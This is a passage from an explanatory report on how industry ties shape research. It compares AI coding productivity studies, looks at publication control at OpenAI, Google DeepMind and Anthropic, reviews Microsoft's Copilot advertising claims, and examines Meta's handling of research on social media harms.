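2. The expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625.
3. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives about 1.21.

Twice as much code therefore yields only 21% more output at the next stage. Even unlimited code would yield only 26% more, because people still have to review it, test it and decide what to release. The overloaded reviewers in He and colleagues' study are an example of this limit.

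More new apps are also appearing in the big app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the extra apps are poor or need more time to find users. They also could not randomize who adopted the tools, and a programmer may try a new tool just as a busy project begins. To check for this, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI, and they found no sign that adopters' output had already been growing faster than their matches' output.

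Microsoft supplied internal usage records for the study. Wharton's Mack Institute and the Chicago AI Incubator partly funded it. Demirer and Musolff had also worked with Microsoft employees on the earlier Copilot trials, and the National Bureau of Economic Research version notes that at least one author disclosed further relevant relationships. The study is therefore only partly independent. Yet its main conclusion is awkward for Microsoft, because it implies that the usual measures of coding activity greatly overstate how much AI increases software releases.

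### The studies side by side

| Study | Task | Participants | Tools | Company involvement | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Toy web server | 95 freelancers | Code completion, 2022 | Microsoft and GitHub co-wrote it | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | Normal work at three companies | 4,867 developers | Code completion, 2022–23 | Microsoft co-wrote it | 26% more pull requests among users |
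| Paradis and colleagues | Set task in unfamiliar code | 96 Google engineers | Three AI features, 2024 | Google wrote it | 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues | Own tasks in familiar projects | 16 open-source developers | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | No company author | 19% more time |
| METR | Own tasks in familiar projects | 57 open-source developers | Newer tools and agents, from August 2025 | No company author | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |
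| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Normal work at Microsoft | Microsoft engineers | Command-line agents, 2026 | Microsoft wrote it | 24% more merged pull requests |
| He and colleagues | Normal work at one company | 802 developers | Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–26 | A customer supplied data | 46% more pull requests |
| Demirer and colleagues | Public projects on GitHub | Over 100,000 developers | Code completion to agents, 2022–26 | Microsoft supplied data | 180% more commits, 30% more releases |

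Company involvement does not predict the size of these results well. He et al. found a larger increase in pull requests than Microsoft's researchers did for tools from roughly the same period. METR's estimate for returning developers went from 19% more time on tasks with AI to 18% less within about a year. This change of 37 percentage points, with no change of sponsor, is nearly as large as the gap between METR's 2025 result and Google's. Better tools probably account for part of it, but the pay and the choice of tasks also changed. The intervals for METR's two estimates also overlap slightly.

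Google's trial is the closest comparison to METR's 2025 trial because both timed experienced engineers on fairly realistic work. Their confidence intervals barely overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. But Google's engineers worked on unfamiliar code, where an assistant can help more, while METR's developers already knew their projects very well. Because the trials differed in both sponsor and task, this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

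The age of the code may also matter. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of AI-assisted programming, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI helps with new code and helps less, or does harm, in mature projects. They note that no study they reviewed was designed to test this. The idea fits data from He and colleagues, in which adopting AI raised output by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect was not distinguishable from zero. METR's second trial provides weak evidence against the idea, because the new developers had a smaller estimated saving even though their projects included smaller and less mature ones.

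Even if task and setting explain most of the differences, sponsors may still have influenced the results, because a sponsor often chooses the task. Adjusting for the setting would hide the effect of GitHub's decision to test Copilot on building a simple web server, just as Oostrom's method leaves out the effect of a drug company's choice of a weak rival drug. However, university researchers also chose short laboratory exercises, which are cheap and easy to score, so convenience can lead to the same design as commercial interest.

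There is little evidence that funding alone explains why METR and the vendors disagreed, but a moderate effect cannot be ruled out. Oostrom could compare trials of the same drugs under different sponsors, but no two of the coding studies above gave similar programmers the same tool and task. For a closer comparison, a university team could repeat Google's study with a tool that anyone can buy, or a vendor could pay for a trial that follows METR's design.

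Outsiders can already recheck some of this work. METR released the data from both of its trials, and TFD used it to run a separate analysis within three weeks of the second report. He and colleagues published their analysis code, but the company's records remain private. Other researchers can therefore inspect the method but cannot rerun it on the same developers.

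## What AI developers let their own researchers publish

METR could collect its own data on programmers, but only OpenAI can collect a year of ChatGPT conversations. Much of the research on how people use chatbots at work therefore comes from the developers' own economists, and the developers can decide what those economists publish.

### OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The report relied on four unnamed sources, according to the passage quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. They said the change had contributed to at least two people leaving the company's economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. According to the sources, his farewell message described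 a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should also "build the solutions". His memo is compatible with both accounts. A company can offer remedies without suppressing research, but managers who expect a remedy alongside every problem may delay a paper that reports job losses without offering one.

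WIRED obtained a copy of Kwon's memo, and METR's staff profile *Tom Cunningham* confirms that he now works there and co-wrote OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT. The reluctance to publish is still an allegation, because outsiders know the farewell message only through WIRED's sources and Cunningham declined to comment. No withheld paper has surfaced, so nobody can compare unpublished research with published research the way Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. WIRED's sources said the company had become "more guarded", but later coverage used stronger language. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* referred to accusations of censorship.

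Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had already moved its economic research team to another part of the company in October 2024, when it disbanded the AGI Readiness group that the team belonged to. The group studied how prepared the world was for very capable AI.

OpenAI has continued to publish on jobs since the WIRED story. *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) covered 921 occupations and 148 million US jobs, and sorted them by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. It argued that early evidence did not show a simple pattern of displacement. In November 2026, *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with the freelancing site Upwork, reported shifting demand for freelance work, along with larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both reports emphasise adjustment more than loss, which could reflect either the company's caution about bad news or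 what its economists found.

In June 2026 OpenAI invited outside economists to propose projects for an Economic Research Exchange. Researchers it funds must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's own economists and coordinate publication through "the agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the Exchange will allow credible research that goes beyond traditional datasets while protecting users' privacy. Some review is necessary, because a careless paper could expose private conversations. But these terms also give the company early warning of unwelcome results, and possibly a chance to delay publication, so the researchers will be only partly independent.

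### Usage studies that only the developer can run

Three developers published studies in autumn 2026 of how scientists use their chatbots. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Its three authors all work for OpenAI, and two also hold university posts. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) started from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini. Fifteen of its 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an employer, and the other three are from MIT FutureTech, a university research group.

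Since nobody can read 15 million conversations, software has to sort them. Codreanu and colleagues used three stages:

1. A classifier removed conversations that were not about work, or that were educational.
2. A filter kept only the occupations in which research is concentrated.
3. A second classifier picked out the scientific work, because those occupations also include people who are not scientists.

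Small classification errors can matter a great deal. Suppose 2% of a million conversations are scientific, and a classifier finds all 20,000 of them but also wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. That adds 9,800 conversations, so about a third of the resulting sample is not scientific. If earlier filters had raised the scientific share to half, the same error rate would make only about 1% of the sample unscientific. The staged approach is therefore sensible, but outsiders cannot measure its error rate without reading conversations that Google has good reason to keep private.

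Developers do release usage totals. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) accompanied a public dataset on how consumers in nearly 100 countries use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. An economist can follow these figures over time and compare them with employment statistics to see, for example, whether ChatGPT use for marketing rises in countries where marketing jobs are disappearing. But she cannot check whether OpenAI's software labelled the conversations correctly, or regroup them to answer a question that the 165 categories don't fit.

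The choice of users also limits what these studies can find. Everyone in Liao and colleagues' sample had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, so the study leaves out scientists who tried the product and gave up. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and scientists followed up on about a third of requests, for instance to have the output checked or revised. The sample suits these findings because they describe people who use ChatGPT. It is less suited to the paper's last finding, that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and all but six thought AI would bring it sooner. This is a forecast by people who already use the product,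 and it does not measure whether research has become faster.

### Estimating time savings from conversations

Usage records also lack a baseline. They contain the conversation in which someone wrote a report with a chatbot, but a developer that wants to calculate the time saved has to estimate how long the same person would have taken without one.

Anthropic cites an observational study of its own data in which AI cut the time for some tasks by 80%. For that study, Anthropic had Claude read conversations and estimate how long each task would take with AI and without it. Suppose Claude judges that a report would take 90 minutes alone and 18 with help:

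1. The estimated saving is (90 − 18) / 90 = 80%.
2. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking the report after closing the chat, the true time with AI is 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%.
3. If she would really have needed only 60 minutes on her own, the saving is (60 − 48) / 60 = 20%.

Errors can also go the other way if Claude underestimates how long people take. The method is cheap and covers far more kinds of work than any trial could, but its accuracy depends on a model's estimates for people it has little information about. The company that sells the model also chose the method.

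Anthropic also describes the result inconsistently, writing both that AI can "speed up some tasks by 80%" and that it can reduce the time they take by 80%. An 80% cut in time means working five times as fast, so the first wording understates the gain, as GitHub's "55% faster" does.

### Anthropic's trial of AI and learning

Anthropic has also published a result that is awkward for any company selling AI coding tools. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial to test whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellowship programme. The assistant they tested ran on GPT-4o, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

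The researchers recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each participant received a flat $150.

1. Everyone did a short warm-up exercise without AI.
2. They then had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, working as fast as they could. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer.
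3. Everyone took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI. It tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the main concepts.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67% (p = 0.010). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points rather than 17, but either would be a large difference. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, and with only 52 people, the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

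People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, while everyone with AI completed it, so the 35-minute limit may have hidden part of AI's advantage.

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before the main trial. In the first two, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers moved to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recording. In the last pilot, with 20 participants, AI users scored lower on the quiz but were significantly faster. The recordings showed that some people without AI had got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. In the main trial the researchers gave everyone syntax hints, and the difference in speed was no longer significant. The change was reasonable, since they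 wanted to measure how well people learned Trio. It also went against the sponsor's commercial interest, because it removed an obstacle that AI is good at overcoming, and a company that wanted to advertise faster coding would have kept the earlier design.

The researchers pre-registered the trial and submitted the quiz's marking scheme before running it. They also published annotated transcripts of the screen recordings, so outsiders can check how they classified participants' behaviour.

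That classification produced the most encouraging result for AI companies. The twelve participants who relied on the assistant to write or fix their code averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the twelve who asked it for explanations or conceptual help averaged about 69%, close to the group without AI. This could mean that programmers can avoid the loss by using AI differently, or that people who ask conceptual questions learn more anyway, since participants chose how to use the assistant. The researchers split these 24 people into six patterns of use, and the pattern with the highest average score, 86%, included only two people. Anthropic acknowledges that this part of the study does not establish cause and effect.

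Anthropic reported the main result, lower quiz scores, near the top of its blog post. It called the findings preliminary and noted that a quiz taken minutes after the task may not predict long-term skill. It also addressed the apparent conflict with its 80% figure, suggesting that AI could speed up familiar work and still hinder people who are learning something new. Towards the end, it recommended learning modes in AI products, including its own Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Anthropic thus presented a product feature as a remedy for the harm, although the trial did not test any of these modes.

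*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a later study by other researchers on how people practise elite skills, relies on the trial for causal evidence because its own field data could not show that AI had caused the observed changes.

### What an unfavourable paper reveals about publication control

The trial shows that Anthropic does not block every result unfavourable to AI, and the Copilot diary study shows the same for Microsoft. Neither study shows how often a company withholds such results, because that would require knowing how many it has in total.

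Suppose one developer runs four studies, gets unfavourable results in two, and publishes all four. Another runs 40, gets unfavourable results in 20, and publishes two of those 20. Readers see two unfavourable papers from each developer and cannot tell which one withheld results, because AI companies have no duty to register their studies. Pre-registration helps with individual studies. If Anthropic had dropped the skills trial, anyone who found its registration could have asked what happened.

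Publishing an unfavourable result can also do a company little harm. The skills trial tested a rival's model, and its warning applies to every AI coding tool, so it gives customers no reason to switch away from Claude. Anthropic also presents itself as a careful developer, and candour about AI's drawbacks supports that reputation. The trial is therefore a weak test of what the company would do with a finding that hurt Claude alone, though these motives don't make its results less reliable. A stronger test would be a study that found Claude did more harm than its competitors, or one that gave large customers a reason to cancel.

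### A survey of scientists

Developers also ask users how much time they save. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists, who reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. Their abstract describes the saving as self-reported.

People can be badly wrong about their own productivity, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey's sample may also have favoured AI, because the researchers found the scientists through online panels, where frequent AI users may be over-represented. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If respondents did not subtract this time, someone who reported saving seven hours and spent a quarter of them checking would have saved just over five.

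Some of the survey's findings were unfavourable to Google. About 41% of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments. They also reported a shift towards safer research questions. Saving time may therefore increase ideas more than discoveries, much as extra code led to relatively few extra releases in Demirer and colleagues' study.

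University researchers rely on self-reports too. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 US adults. A third of workers said AI saved them at least an hour a week, but the 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. An average can therefore be a poor guide to a typical worker's experience, and the same may be true of the scientists' seven hours. Because the survey also included workers who don't use AI, it is a better basis for claims about workers in general than a sample of a product's users. It found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly.

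### Microsoft's Copilot advertisements

In 2025 the National Advertising Division, which the US advertising industry set up to regulate itself, examined how Microsoft had turned survey answers into a productivity claim for Microsoft 365 Copilot. This product is an assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs, and is separate from GitHub's coding tool. The division opened the inquiry as part of its routine monitoring (National Advertising Division, 2025).

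Microsoft claimed on its website that the share of users who "say they are more productive" was 67% after six weeks with Copilot, 70% after ten and 75% after longer use. It based the claim on a survey in which 885 people who used Copilot at work rated their agreement with statements about its benefits on a five-point scale. The National Advertising Division found that the survey measured perceived productivity, and that the claim sounded objective despite the word "say" because it gave precise percentages and periods. It also thought that people who know Copilot is meant to raise productivity may be inclined to report that it does. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

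Unsatisfied users quitting could also explain the rise from 67% to 75%. The survey compared people who had used Copilot for different lengths of time, and those who find a tool useless tend to stop using it. If 100 people start and 67 feel more productive, the share reaches 75% once 11 of the other 33 quit, even if Copilot helps no one more than before.

Microsoft removed five other claims from its website during the inquiry, including that Copilot users complete everyday tasks 29% faster and write first drafts 43% faster, and that customers could expect a return of 112% to 457% over three years. Microsoft said it removed them in the ordinary course of business. The National Advertising Division did not examine whether these claims were true, so their removal is not evidence that they were false.

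BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) announced that Microsoft had adequate support for several other claims about what Copilot can do, such as summarising documents. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations. The review covered only how Microsoft advertised its findings and did not require the company to release the survey data or run a better study.

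### Publication rules at Google

In December 2020, Timnit Gebru left Google in a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. She co-led the company's AI ethics team and was one of its best-known critics of the technology. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Google said that the paper had ignored relevant research. It also said that it had accepted Gebru's resignation, but she said it had fired her. The paper appeared at an academic conference a few months later.

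In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its rules on publishing. The story came from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, said the rules reportedly included a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* added that DeepMind had barred some papers outright, including ones with sensitive information about Gemini. Many outlets repeated these details, but all relied on the Financial Times, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

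The reported embargo covers "strategic" papers on generative AI and seems mainly meant to keep useful techniques from competitors. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A current DeepMind researcher, quoted by Slashdot, could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now. Keeping techniques secret does not bias the evidence on whether AI helps or harms people. But the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was also reluctant to publish comparisons in which Gemini did badly, and withholding those would bias the evidence. An approval process designed to protect trade secrets can also block an embarrassing result, and outsiders would see no paper in either case.

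Strict rules may also lead some researchers to leave a laboratory. According to data from the research firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), DeepMind became less able to attract and keep talent around the time the rules tightened. A quarter of the people who left in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic. Zeki's researchers suggest that the rules made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who want to publish, but the timing alone does not rule out better pay or prospects elsewhere as the cause.

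## Meta and research on the harms of social media

Accounts of OpenAI and DeepMind withholding research rely mostly on unnamed sources. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces similar accusations, but lawsuits have forced it to hand over internal documents, and outsiders have closely examined its work with academics.

The case is also a useful guide to AI because Facebook and Instagram use algorithms to decide which posts each person sees, so research on their harms is partly research on the effects of automated systems. Much like a chatbot maker, Meta holds the records of what people saw and did, and it funds or works with many of the academics who study the consequences.

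### Industry ties in leading journals

To measure how common these ties are, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The same four researchers wrote the 2025 paper on industry influence in technology research. They looked for ties in three steps:

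1. They searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, and companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships for links between the articles' 1,210 authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.
2. They counted three kinds of link: funding, employment, and writing a paper with a company employee.
3. They classed an article as tied if at least one author had a link within the period that the journal's disclosure rules cover, which is three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*.

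By this measure, 49% of the articles had a disclosable tie, but a reader could identify one from the article itself in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. Most authors (79%) had no ties, and the most connected tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

Some editors and peer reviewers had ties too. Academics edited 167 of the articles, and 35% of those had an editor with a tie recent enough to disclose. None of the published articles mentioned it. Among the 82 peer reviewers who had agreed to be named, 30% had recent ties.

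Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that at least four in five articles had an author, editor or reviewer with ties. They had found that 194 of the 295 articles had an author or editor with ties. If each of the other 101 had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, about half would have at least one reviewer with ties. This simplified calculation puts the share of all articles with ties at 83%, close to their published estimate of 80%. It assumes that reviewers who let journals name them are as likely to have ties as those who don't.

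The method misses a lot of funding. For the many editors whose CVs the researchers could read, the public sources showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded them. The method would also often miss shares, consulting fees and unrestricted gifts. But it defines a tie broadly. A sociologist who wrote one paper with a Microsoft scientist has a tie, even if her next article is about Facebook. The researchers argue that this is appropriate because a study of one platform can affect its competitors, but such a link is much weaker evidence of influence than a large grant from Meta.

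They also sorted the articles into five topics based on the earlier work they cited. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms' structure and dynamics affect what spreads. This pattern fits the concern that company money shifts attention from the product's design to users' behaviour. But the study cannot show whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers who already had them, and research on network structure may need less help from companies. In mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits against Meta described below, ties were about as common as in the articles overall.

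The study measured the articles' industry ties and topics. It did not test whether articles with ties reached different conclusions from independent ones on the same question, a comparison Oostrom made for drugs, so it gives no reason to think that half of these articles are wrong.

Its authors declare small industry ties of their own. Google and Meta paid for conference accommodation for two of them, and one was on a team with a $50,000 Meta grant, although he received none of the money. They have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so readers cannot check how they classified each author. *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (O'Connor, 2026), written by one of the four, describes complaints about their work, often from academics with company ties, that the comparison with tobacco is unfair and the tone polemical.

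### The 2020 election studies

The best-known collaboration between Meta and academics tested how Facebook and Instagram affected people during the 2020 US election. Meta funded the research but agreed to unusual limits on its control over it. According to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the academics chose the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academic authors had the final say on the writing.

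These terms dealt well with selective publication, because Meta gave up its veto before anyone knew the results. Munger, a political scientist outside the project, endorsed that feature and said he trusted the academics' integrity. But Meta kept much of the control over the data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a later critique, objects that the company controlled how data were collected and prepared, and that academics relied on its software to classify content. Although the academics could write whatever they concluded, they could not independently check all the evidence they used.

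Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy in "Independence by permission" (*Science*, 2023). However, he did not consider the project a model for future collaborations, because the academics had only as much independence as Meta allowed. By contrast, Andrew Guess, one of the lead academics, called the studies a successful model for producing credible evidence while protecting users' privacy (Princeton SPIA announcement, 2023).

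From late September to late December 2020, Guess and his co-authors tested the effects of the ranking algorithm on 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Some got a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithmic feed. According to the summary of *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes did not become measurably less polarised. The paper's conclusion that algorithms might not be the root cause of growing polarisation suited Meta.

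### Changes to the algorithm during the experiment

Meta had changed the algorithm partway through the experiment. Around the election, it introduced 63 emergency measures, which it called "break-glass" changes, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the group with the algorithmic feed therefore used Facebook's normal ranking for only part of the experiment.

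Guess's team had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. The two figures measure different things, but combining them gives a rough idea of how much the emergency changes could matter:

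1. If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed was about 59.
2. If the emergency changes had cut it by 24% throughout the experiment, the normal algorithm would have given 59 / 0.76 ≈ 78. The algorithm's advantage would have been 22%, about half the published figure.
3. The fall began on 3 November, so it covered only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Allowing for this gives roughly 68, and an advantage of 32%.

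The normal algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, though by a smaller margin. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that their 24% figure might partly reflect other changes in election news. The emergency measures' effect on the polarisation result is harder to estimate. If they made the algorithmic feed calmer than usual, the experiment could have missed some of the harm the normal algorithm does.

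Guess's team had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but the paper did not report the 63 changes. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about its actions during the study, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta and its academic partners said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science* published the criticism but decided the paper did not need a correction.

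There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to make them during a disputed election. But it is still a problem that a company can alter its product during an experiment. Guess's team had pre-registered their design, but nobody requires a platform to register changes to its algorithm. The exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

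Bagchi and colleagues declare that Meta did not help fund, plan or review their critique. But they needed a data-sharing agreement with Meta to write it, and Meta had not updated the shared dataset since 2022.

Some of the project's other findings were less favourable to Meta. The researchers reported that algorithms strongly influence what people see, and that liberals and conservatives on Facebook see very different political news. Messing, then at New York University, argued that the data in the paper on political news did not support its claim that the algorithm increased this separation. The researchers defended their claim.

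An experiment on X in 2024, run without the platform's help, reached a different conclusion about polarisation. Its researchers used a browser extension to change how often 1,256 volunteers saw posts expressing partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes. Science Media Centre Spain reported that after ten days, polarisation had risen among those who saw more of these posts and fallen among those who saw fewer. Sponsorship is one difference between this experiment and Meta's, but the platform, the year and the treatment also differed. Removing hostile posts is a much more targeted change than sorting a feed by time. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Meta's experiment can no longer be directly replicated because both of its platforms have changed so much since 2020.

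### Different thresholds for benefits and harms

In another election study, researchers asked people to deactivate their accounts before the vote. They estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015, meaning that if leaving had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large only 1.5% of the time. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the researchers did not count the result as significant.

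The correction is needed because a study with many outcomes will usually produce at least one statistically significant result by chance. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One common correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If 0.015 were the smallest of five p-values, the corrected value would be 0.015 × 5 = 0.075.

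Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) object that Meta's researchers had used looser significance thresholds for benefits. A Meta study of well-being accepted any p-value below 0.1, and studies of Facebook's effect on voter turnout used the usual 0.05. The Trump result would have met both thresholds.

This comparison is weak evidence of bias in the election study. The academics had the final say over the study and pre-registered their threshold, and the paper's abstract reports that the possible loss of Trump votes missed that threshold. A study with one main outcome, such as turnout, may not need a correction. The well-being study's threshold of 0.1 is harder to defend, because it allows twice as many false positives as the usual 0.05.

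The objection applies more strongly to Meta's research as a whole, because consistently using looser thresholds for benefits than for harms would make the product look better even if each team had a good reason for its choice. Readers can also mistake "not significant" for "no effect". The uncorrected p-value of 0.015 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 4.7% fewer Trump votes, which includes effects large enough to matter in a close election.

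### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on an internal study, Project Mercury, that asked people to stop using Facebook. After a week, they reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely and comparing themselves less with others, according to internal documents quoted in a court filing by US school districts that are suing Meta. The districts allege that Meta then shut the research down instead of publishing it (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025).

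Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome *expectation effects*. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and if they expect to feel better, they may report that they do. Stone said Meta stopped because the pilot had failed to solve this problem, according to LegalReader.

Participants' expectations are a serious difficulty for a pilot study like this, since people know whether they have given up Facebook for a week. But one Meta employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another asked whether keeping quiet would make Meta look like the cigarette companies, according to Firstpost. The school districts' lawyers chose which messages to quote, so outsiders would need the study's full data and design to judge who was right.

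Meta did take part in a similar published study, as part of the election project. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, found that people who left either platform before the election felt slightly better. Meta employees co-wrote the paper, but three outside academics held "final control rights" over it. Meta therefore does not block every unfavourable result on this question. The outcomes may have differed because Meta had already given up its veto over the election studies but could stop Mercury at any time.

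### Research on children in virtual reality

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed evidence of harm to children using its virtual reality headsets. PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reported that they were among six current and former employees who alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research after Congress began scrutinising the company in 2021. Savage said Meta had told her not to study the kinds of harm children were experiencing. According to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*, Sattizahn said the company had ordered him to erase evidence that adults were soliciting children in Germany.

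Meta called the allegations "nonsense". It said the employees had picked examples to fit a false narrative, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies from its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. It also said any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*, his written answers to the senators, Sattizahn (2025) called Meta's response "dishonest, at best".

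The number of approved studies does not refute the main allegation, because it leaves out how many proposals the lawyers rejected and what they removed from the studies that went ahead. The privacy argument is stronger, because a company can have a legal duty to delete information about a child that it collected without a parent's consent. But the company could usually keep an anonymous record of what happened, so evidence of whether Meta deleted only personal details or also the findings would be decisive. Testimony to Congress did not settle this, because nobody there had to rule on it.

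### Court cases and unsealed documents in 2026

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a woman who had used their platforms compulsively as a child, and awarded her $6 million. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits re minors social media addiction USA*, a judge refused a new trial in June. Meta appealed in July. The verdict concerned harm to one user and did not settle the disputes over Mercury or virtual reality.

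In August, four states went to trial in California over claims that Meta had hidden harms to young people. Their case relied heavily on Meta's internal research. Less than ten days later, Meta settled with attorneys general from across the country for up to $17.1 billion, so the jury never decided whether the company had concealed anything. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

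In a separate trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst defended keeping user research private. He told the jury that after a famous leak he had seen how outsiders could misinterpret and misrepresent such research, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. This risk is real, especially for a small survey taken out of context, but it also applies to favourable research, and Meta has published plenty of favourable research.

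The lawsuits continued to produce evidence after the settlement. In September a federal judge ordered Meta to review its claims of legal privilege over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with an abbreviation for attorney-client privilege. Tobacco companies had also used lawyers' involvement to keep research out of court.

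Documents unsealed in October give the most direct evidence so far of Meta's lawyers influencing research. In one exchange, staff complained that the legal department was trying to block or redesign a study of young people's social and emotional lives that Meta was running with the University of Chicago. They asked whether the lawyers would approve a version that asked only about positive outcomes, and whether the lawyers would reject any study that followed people over time. In *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, O'Connor (2026) explains that either restriction would make harm harder to find. A survey that asks only about support from friends cannot detect loneliness, and a short study is likely to miss a slow decline.

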